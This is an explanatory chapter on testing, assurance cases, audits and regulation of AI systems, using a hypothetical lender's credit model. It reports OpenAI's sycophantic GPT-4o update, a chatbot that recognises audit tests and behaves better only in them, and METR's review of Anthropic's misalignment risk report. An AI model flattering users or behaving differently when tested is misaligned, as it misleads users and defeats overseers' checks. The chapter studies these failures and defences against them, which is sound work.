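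The lender can test how explanations affect its own officers' decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals information in stages, to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. An officer could decide on each file first alone, then after seeing the prediction, and again after reading the explanation. Comparing the last two decisions shows what the explanation added. Some files should contain wrong predictions, because an explanation that helps only when the model is right gives little protection against its errors.

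### What the law asks for

European law now requires something close to faithfulness in explanations. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The company that produced the assessment claimed trade secret protection for the details. According to the Austrian court, the information she did receive suggested that her credit standing was very good.

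The Court of Justice of the European Union held that data protection law gives people in this position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must let them "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Resubmitting the data with that change tests this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, directly.

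The right does not guarantee that applicants can run the test themselves. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The lender could offer refused applicants a page where they change their own figures and see the result. The page would help honest applicants but also show others which false income to enter, so the lender would have to verify documents before approving anyone.

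Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including creditworthiness assessments. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the rule in the Austrian case, it does not require the decision to be fully automated. When an officer makes the final decision, a test of the model alone can't establish the system's role. If officers refuse 12% of a set of files without the model's output and 21% of the same files with it, a letter saying that the model merely "supported" the officer would be hard to defend.

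In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or explain how to request them. "You did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what change would help.

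Altering the named inputs can show that they affected the score, but not which reasons are the principal ones, because that depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The official interpretation of Regulation B allows at least two comparisons, one with everyone who applied and one with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. For the same applicant, one of these put income first and the other put debt first. Here the lender could list both reasons. With 30 inputs and a letter that gives four reasons, two lawful methods could produce quite different letters.

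### Models that people can read

Some researchers think the lender should avoid the problem by using an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough for people to follow its actual calculation. Examples include a short points table and the formula at the start of this section. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in 2019. She argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the original. For data in orderly tables, such as loan applications, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. With the lender's formula, staff can calculate the required debt cut as (40 − 25)/3 = 5 instead of estimating it.

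The usual reply is that some tasks need complex models. No known points table recognises faces or answers customers' questions as well as a large neural network does. Even for loans, a small loss of accuracy can harm applicants. If a simple model wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants and a complex one 10%, then among 50,000 such applicants a year, the simple model denies 1,000 more people a loan they would have repaid, and an accurate explanation of the refusal may not make up for that.

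A readable model doesn't guarantee better decisions. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict the output of a simple, visible model more easily, but were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers thought the extra information might have distracted participants. A readable model removes doubt about whether the explanation matches the calculation, but it can still contain a bad rule or receive wrong inputs.

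I think Rudin's argument is strong enough that the lender should start by building the best simple model it can. It should then compare that model with the complicated one on the same past loans, and adopt the complicated one only if the gain is large enough to justify the extra testing and the explanations that will sometimes be false. The lender can't choose a simple model for the chatbot, but it can have the chatbot quote the screening model's calculated reason word for word, because a language model that never saw the calculation can only guess why the loan was refused.

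## Combining the results into a release decision

Averaging the results for fairness, changing data, unusual scenarios and explanations would be a poor way for the lender to decide whether to use the model. A model that scored 95 out of 100 for fairness, 95 for its explanations and 20 for unusual scenarios would average 70, which would hide the failure from the person approving the release.

An *assurance case* keeps the results separate. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The method comes from the *safety cases* that engineers write for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Safety cases developed in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025). *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the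 method to fairness. It treats a statistical measure as insufficient by itself, partly because somebody also has to justify choosing it.

### Building the lender's case

The lender starts with the claim it wants to support, which is that version 3.2 of its model is acceptable for screening online applications for personal loans of up to $15,000. It defines "acceptable" as meeting every limit in the test plan.

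Next, the lender needs an argument. To build it, staff list the ways the model could harm applicants and write a testable claim about each. If the model meets all these claims, and the list includes every serious harm, the main claim follows. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call a condition like the completeness of the list a side claim and want evidence for it too. The lender could use its hazard analysis records as that evidence.

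The lender then attaches its evidence. This short example has three smaller claims, and their results are invented. A full case would also cover refusal letters, other groups and fraud.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's and men's false positive rates differ by at most 3 points | 2,000 women and 6,000 men who repaid, difference 0 points (−1.5 to 1.5) | Passed |
| Raising income by 10% never turns an approval into a refusal | Nine reversals in 5,000 applications, all at incomes that rose above $150,000 | Failed |
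| The model wrongly flags at most 15% of creditworthy students | 4 of 40 flagged, or 10% (about 4% to 23%) | Inconclusive |

Evidence also needs a stated reason why it supports the claim. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls this a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For the first row, the warrant is that applicants, staff and lawyers agreed that wrongful refusals were the harm to compare first.

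The lender also writes down its assumptions, for example that applicants still resemble those of 2024 and that staff recorded defaults the same way for women and men. Finally, it lists the known gaps, the largest being that the first and third tests leave out everyone staff turned down in 2024.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking whether each piece of evidence can distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure of this, for evidence e and claim c, is

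(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

If the true difference between women and men is zero, the lender's test has about a 94% chance of passing. If the true difference is exactly at the 3-point limit, the chance is about 2.5%. Together, these chances give a measure of 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. For the lender's web page about fairness, the measure is about zero.

A list of unresolved doubts is more useful to the person approving the release than a single level of confidence for the whole case. If the main claim depends on eight independent statements, and the lender is 95% sure of each, it can be only 66% sure of them all. But the inputs to such a calculation are usually guesses. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examined 12 published ways to calculate confidence and found that every one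 could give implausible results. It also notes that proponents usually offer an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment.

### What each result should trigger

The evidence doesn't support the lender's main claim, because one of the smaller claims failed and another is undecided. The lender could still release the model for a narrower use. It should write rules like these before testing:

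| Result | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Passed | Release under the tested conditions |
| Failed, in cases the lender can recognise beforehand | Restrict the use to exclude those cases |
| Inconclusive | Collect more data, and keep the affected people out of the release meanwhile |
| Failed in ordinary cases, or in ways the lender can't predict | Stop and rebuild |

The lender can recognise incomes above $150,000, so it sends those applications to loan officers. Because it chose that boundary after seeing the nine failures, it has to check it on new applications. If it finds no reversals in 3,000 new applications below $150,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the reversal rate. Staff also have to test that the software passes the higher-income applications to loan officers and that the officers make sensible decisions about them.

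The lender needs data from more students who repaid their loans. If the model's actual false positive rate for students is 10%, it would have an 80% chance of passing a test on about 280 creditworthy students. Loan officers can decide these applications while the model scores them without affecting the decisions, but the lender will then wait a year for the outcomes.

Delaying a release can also do harm. If officers wrongly refuse 30% of creditworthy students, the model is probably better for students even though it hasn't met its limit. The lender could then run a limited trial in which a second officer checks each refusal, and call it a trial rather than claim that the model passed.

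Both restrictions change who the model screens, so the lender has to exclude students and high earners and recalculate the comparison between women and men before it can say that the pass also holds for the narrower claim.

### Records and automatic checks

Six months later, someone may ask why the lender released the model. To answer, staff need to trace the principle of fairness to the claim about women and men, then to the test, the result and the decision. Tracing these links also shows which principles have no test.

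The records must identify exactly what staff tested, including the model file, the data, the refusal threshold and the code that prepares the inputs. Software can calculate a *fingerprint* for each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. This is more reliable than a file name, because someone can replace a file and keep its name. If the fingerprint of the model in use differs from the one in the test record, the lender has no test results for that model.

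A *release gate* is a program that checks such records and blocks a release if they are incomplete. The lender's gate could require that:

- the fingerprints match;
- every claim in the test plan has a result that has not expired;
- each confidence interval lies within its tolerance band, or the release excludes the affected applicants;
- a named person has approved the known gaps.

The gate should block the release when a result is missing, as well as when a test fails. Otherwise, a team could pass by skipping a difficult test. But a gate can check only what somebody has thought to include. For example, it could confirm that a file called "hazard analysis" exists without detecting that the analysis omits students.

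People outside the project need a shorter account. A *model card* summarises a model's purpose, data, test results and limits, and a *system card* also covers the safeguards around it. These documents go out of date when developers change the model without updating them, so it helps to generate the figures directly from the test records. Many companies disclose little. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' disclosures out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

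Finally, the lender should name one person responsible for approving releases, one who can stop the model at any hour, and a deputy for each. The person who approves releases shouldn't receive a bonus for launching on time.

### When evidence expires

Test results describe a particular version of a system under particular conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that judges test results and was validated on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, that validation provides no evidence about how well the tool judges the changed parts. The lender can set an expiry date for each result and list the events that would invalidate it sooner.

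| Evidence | Expires after | Expires earlier if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of women and men | 12 months | The model, threshold or application form changes, or a drift alarm leads staff to find more errors |
| Income test | No fixed date | The model or the code that prepares its inputs changes |
| Check of officers' decisions | 6 months | Their instructions or workload change substantially |

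The dates are judgements, and a lender in a fast-changing market might choose shorter periods. An expired result may still be correct, but the lender needs to check it before relying on it. The income test takes little time, so staff can rerun it for every new version.

A language model that grades a chatbot's answers needs the same treatment. If the supplier updates the grading model, the chatbot's scores may change even if the chatbot stays the same.

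### Many prototypes, little evidence from production

Designing this process is easier than showing that it works in a busy organisation. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies on responsible AI in production, selected from 2,590 database records, plus citations and recent conferences.

The studies ranged from conceptual frameworks and prototypes to benchmark experiments, case studies and real deployments, though long-term use in production was less common. The reviewers treat their maturity ratings as a rough comparison because studies use terms such as "deployment" differently. They excluded purely conceptual discussions of ethics and favoured studies with more mature evidence, so production tests probably make up an even smaller share of the wider literature.

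The studies also concentrated on the later stages of development. The review's chart has 34 entries for deployment and 30 for monitoring, but only one for data labelling. This gap is serious because biased labels can undermine every later fairness test.

Nirujan and colleagues found that existing methods rarely connect monitoring, records of a model's history, human responsibility and evidence of compliance. At the lender, a drift alarm might reach an engineer who has no authority to stop the model and never reach the manager who does. One study in the review describes a more complete process, in which a registry run by the American College of Radiology compares the output of imaging AI with diagnoses extracted from radiologists' reports, and hospital staff can investigate disagreements. Some disagreements may be extraction errors, because a language model extracts the diagnoses.

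Evidence from ordinary software projects is also discouraging. Foalem and colleagues, whose work the review summarises, examined 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. Although the developers had chosen to install these tools, they usually logged technical measures such as training performance and rarely kept fairness results or error rates for subgroups. Open-source projects may differ from banks and hospitals.

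### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how favourable results can lead to a bad release. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning too flattering and agreeable. It also reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The company's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and its published guidelines for the model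 discouraged it. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. This could encourage flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

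The same preference made the A/B test weak evidence, because users might like an update for being more helpful or for flattering them. Their approval therefore could not show whether the update was good or sycophantic. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, the test's weight on this question was close to zero, however many users took part.

The testers' unease was vague, but it was a possible sign of the fault. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault that no test measures, and that testers sense something odd in 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. After such a warning, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to 31%. Good scores on mathematics and coding tests don't reduce that 31% if the fault is unrelated to either subject.

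With these invented figures, 69% of warnings would still be false alarms. A rule that let any tester block a release permanently would stop many good updates. Holding the release until someone has turned the warning into a test makes more sense. For GPT-4o, staff could have written 200 conversations in which the user was mistaken or about to do something rash, then compared the old and new versions' answers. OpenAI's account covers only an update that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often testers' doubts are unfounded.

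OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release. It also committed to acting on qualitative warnings even when A/B results look good, and to listing known limitations when it announces small updates. The account gives no threshold for any of these problems, which leaves considerable room to argue, as the next launch approaches, over whether a problem is serious enough to block it.

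### Conflicts between properties and optimising for the test

The lender could fix its failed income test by rebuilding the model so that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. But the new model might refuse different people. If the gap between women and men became 2 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5, the claim about that gap, which had passed, would become inconclusive.

Stanford HAI summarises experiments that found such side effects. Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of face pictures and tried to improve one property at a time. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect individuals' data, improved privacy on all four sets but reduced fairness and explainability and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Training for fairness succeeded only on the set with the greatest demographic imbalance. Training on more varied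 images, to improve robustness, had the fewest side effects and also improved accuracy and explainability.

Average results can hide who is harmed. Wasif and colleagues studied institutions that train a shared model without exchanging their data. In a test with Alzheimer's scans, stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points and increased missed diagnoses by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Two methods based on encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. An organisation with enough computing power may therefore avoid much of the conflict between privacy and fairness.

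The third study, in which Cecchini and colleagues scored 11 language models, is weaker evidence of a conflict. GPT-4 led on robustness and accuracy, while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. These models differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that improving one property of a model would harm another.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives examples of harmful interactions between every pair of five properties, including fairness, privacy and robustness. It looks for such interactions on purpose, so the examples show that conflicts are possible but not how often they occur. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025) notes that some properties reinforce each other. For example, an explanation can help developers find unfairness. In an experiment in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality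 is The Solution* (2026), a model based on cause and effect did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability at once. However, it assumed complete knowledge of what causes what, and a lender seldom has that.

The lender should set a minimum for each property before comparing versions, and rerun every test after a fix. If two versions meet all the minimums, the lender can choose between them openly, for example by accepting slightly lower accuracy in exchange for clearer explanations.

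Developers can also improve a test result without improving the property being tested. Kaas and colleagues describe how a company could equalise hiring by selecting one woman for every man, regardless of what caused the original bias. Publishing each group's error rate would expose a lender that closed the gap between men and women by refusing more men who were creditworthy. The lender should also keep some test data away from the developers and tell them only whether a version passed, since detailed results would help them adjust the model to those particular cases. Developers can still learn a little from a pass or fail, so the lender has to replace the data from time to time.

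### Confirmation bias

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, and may look harder for evidence in its favour. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After a Nimrod was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, an official report by Charles Haddon-Cave said the safety case "was riddled with errors. It missed the key dangers." The report also criticised a "culture of paper safety", as quoted in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

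Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is a prominent critic of safety cases. According to Hawkins's summary, she argues that they encourage confirmation bias, often come too late to influence the design, and can become mere paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case entirely free of this bias.

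Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think safety cases for advanced AI are especially exposed to the second problem. Much of the work they reviewed argues that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aircraft engineering, test flights are only one part of the safety argument, and engineers also have to justify decisions made throughout design.

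In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes* (2014), Leveson argued that a required process avoids the bias because nobody selects what to show the regulator. This is a good reason to make some tests compulsory, but a fixed list can omit the important one, and OpenAI's update had passed the tests on its list. Haddon-Cave blamed how the Nimrod case was prepared and concluded that a careful case would have prevented the loss.

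Hawkins proposes that authors look for challenges to their own argument at every step, starting during development. In his example, an insulin pump's list of hazards covers high and low blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that patients can also have allergic reactions to the materials, so the authors have to add that hazard and deal with it. He describes five ways to respond to a challenge, which the lender could use as follows:

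| Challenge | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Staff may have tested a different version | Rebut it by showing that the fingerprints match |
| The model treats some high earners wrongly | Change the system by sending them to officers |
| Payment holidays may have distorted the labels | Justify confidence in the labels by repeating the test with another definition of default |
| Officers may approve files without reading them | Show that the operation works by checking a sample of their decisions |
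| A recession may change who defaults | Monitor early missed payments |

Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt that could overturn part of the argument a *defeater*. They suggest asking a separate team to write a *countercase*, which argues that the main claim is false. That team has the easier task, since it needs only one serious defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until each defeater is either refuted or accepted as a remaining doubt. The lender should therefore keep a record of the defeaters it has answered, along with its answers, so that a reviewer can disagree with them.

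Language models could help find doubts about an assurance case, and *CoDefeater* (2024) tests this idea in two case studies. A model may suggest a doubt that the assurance case's writers overlooked, but a long list of trivial ones could hide it.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that practitioners have used defeaters on real systems, but there is little evidence about how much they help. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found that the evidence for the value of safety cases in general is poor, although all three work in the field. They attribute this partly to a lack of public examples and control studies, and point out that most other safety methods have the same problem. The lender could run its own small experiment by hiding five known faults in a copy of its case and counting how many its reviewers find.

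## Outside checks and legal requirements

So far, everyone who tests the lender's model or criticises its assurance case has worked for the lender. An outsider can repeat the tests without a stake in the launch, and can publish results that the lender might prefer to keep private. An *audit* is an evaluation of a system against stated criteria, by the organisation itself or by an outsider. The value of an outside audit depends on how independent the auditor is, what they can examine, and whether the criteria are public.

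### Independence, access and criteria

An auditor's independence matters most where the lender's staff made choices, such as the 3-point limit and the definition of default. An auditor who gains nothing from a pass has less reason to accept a convenient choice. But the company usually selects and pays the auditor, and an auditor who often fails clients may lose them. Diakopoulos (2026) says in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an internal audit can also have value if the unit that does it has enough power and independence. If the product team does the work, Diakopoulos would call it an evaluation.

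With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and see the outputs. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, quotes the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describing audits as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals". An auditor with this access can check the lender's refusal letters by resubmitting applications with smaller debts, but can't measure the false positive rate, because that requires repayment records. *White-box* access adds the model's parameters, training procedures and code, and *outside-the-box* access adds context such as the training data. Full access to the model would not help an auditor find out whether staff granted payment holidays more readily to one group, because that requires the lender's files.

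Records of real use also let an auditor check the choice of test cases. Suppose the lender's chatbot fails in 2% of simple conversations and 12% of difficult ones. If the lender tells the auditor that 10% of conversations are difficult, a test with that mix will find a failure rate of about 3%. If the true share is 40%, the actual failure rate is 6%. deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the difference between the mix a company declares and the mix in its logs. A larger penalty reduces how much failure a company can hide by misreporting the mix, but no finite penalty completely removes the temptation to do so.

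A language model may also recognise the auditor's tests. Suppose the chatbot fails in 8% of real conversations, recognises three-quarters of the test conversations, and fails 80% less often in those. The auditor would expect to measure 8% × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8), or 3.2%, and might pass the chatbot under a 5% limit. To prevent this, deVadoss suggests that the auditor check real conversations instead:

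1. Before the audit period, the auditor chooses at random which conversations to examine, for example the 14th and the 90th.
2. The auditor publishes a coded version of the list that nobody can read yet and that the auditor can't change later.
3. After the period, the auditor reveals the list, and independent reviewers judge those conversations.

The chatbot can't tell which conversations are audited, so it can't behave better only in those. The method works only if reviewers can judge an answer afterwards, and deVadoss has tried it only on synthetic data.

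Without published criteria, an auditor can offer an opinion but can't show that a company failed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that plans to audit the developers of the most advanced AI are "putting the cart before the horse". These companies seldom make structured, standardised claims that somebody could refute, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. The lender's auditor has an easier job because the claim about women and men already states a measure and a limit.

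### A trial of third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure that outsiders could use for many kinds of AI. They use "audit" for a check of results, usually after release. *Assurance*, in their sense, also covers how people built the system, starts with the first idea, and aims to improve the system. Their framework has four parts:

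- a responsibility matrix, which shows how far each role should be involved at each stage, from senior leaders to the people the system affects;
- an interview protocol with questions for each role;
- a maturity matrix, which rates both the process and the outcome of each task as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading;
- a report template with an overall grade and recommendations.

For example, a team that never considered how people do a task today gets the lowest process rating for that part of the matrix. If the existing method is better than the AI system, the outcome also gets the lowest rating. The lowest overall grade means the company gave too little access for an evaluation, so withholding evidence can't improve a company's grade.

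The researchers tried the framework on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and on a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each, and found problems that a test of outputs would have missed. The firm built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and nobody adequately consulted the intended users. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed the tool. One user of the housing tool wanted concrete information about its effects on people but had no way to get it.

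Kim and colleagues also gave six experts a 10-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their views. Most considered it comprehensive and expected it to be usable. One found it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

The trial supports interviewing people more than it supports this particular framework. The researchers applied the framework themselves and did not compare it with another method, so an experienced consultant might have found the same problems without it. They also used the first system to develop the maturity matrix and then rated that system with it. They did not collect data, performance records or documentation from either organisation, so the outcome ratings remain largely untested. They recruited the experts through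 professional contacts, and the experts judged a presentation rather than using the framework. Nobody interviewed the people in need of housing.

Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory and call for long-term comparisons. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. Still, Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

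### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias at least once a year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

The central figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*:

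impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it or any other limit. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with this law, although it may face a claim under another one.

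The ratio leaves out most of what the lender would want to know. It compares selection rates, so it doesn't show whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ratio also doesn't express uncertainty. In the example with 200 applicants, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are consistent with anything from a serious disadvantage for women to a slight advantage.

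Some tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer invites only the top tenth to an interview. These invented figures show how much that can matter:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Score above the median | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
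| Score in the top tenth | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |

The employer would publish 0.92, while applicants from group B would have less than half the chance of an interview.

The city's rules also leave auditors considerable freedom. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

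### Missing audits and weak enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

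The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It applies only if a tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies using the same software could reach different answers. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might have judged its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because outsiders can't tell which of the employers without a published audit should have had one. Their sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

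A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found weaknesses in New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's law on AI hiring tools. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which itself audits hiring tools under the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent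 Bronx (2025). Complaints can't solve that problem, because candidates who don't know about a tool have no reason to complain.

### What the published ratios hide

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. If 2.3% of ratios are low, as in the first study, about 38% of audits with 20 independent ratios would contain at least one low ratio. The later collection was also much larger.

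The audits that employers publish probably show better results than the full set they commission. Auditors told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, while a published low ratio could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case.

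The results are also uncertain because in 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues assigned all of these applicants to one group at a time, as in the lender's calculation for applicants who did not state their group. Under this assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they instead assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

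Some audits reflected little of the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Auditors may also use test data when there isn't enough real data, and they did so for 16% of the reports. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the scores for made-up applicants. Random scores would show no real difference between groups even if the tool treated those groups differently.

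Companies made broad claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", which resembles the claim that led the FTC to take action against IntelliVision. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

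### The EU AI Act and other schemes

The EU AI Act classes credit scoring and recruitment, among other uses, as high-risk, and sets duties for the companies that develop such systems. Article 10 requires the data for building and testing a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps against them. Article 15 requires the system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life and to cope with errors, faults and attacks. Developers must state the accuracy measures in the instructions.

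The Act doesn't set an acceptable false positive rate or a limit on the difference between women and men. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards.

Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) report in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that a political agreement has since postponed the duties while work on standards and guidance continues.

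Even when the duties apply, the lender won't necessarily need an outside auditor. For credit scoring and hiring, the Act lets developers assess their own compliance. The lender must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, which includes identifying the groups at risk and planning how to correct mistakes. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages companies to involve those groups only "where appropriate".

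Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, then postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Singapore began with voluntary testing, and in 2025 its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. A voluntary scheme can develop methods quickly, but companies that expect bad results can decline to take part.

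### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some developers of advanced AI let outsiders review their assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that harm from *misalignment*, behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, is unlikely to be catastrophic. It resembles an assurance case, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

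The research organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models.

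The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of only the public report would have had too favourable a picture, and they still can't check the reviewers' interpretation of the missing examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its feedback, without altering their conclusions. This is reassuring about their review, but a right of veto makes published reviews in general weaker evidence, because the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

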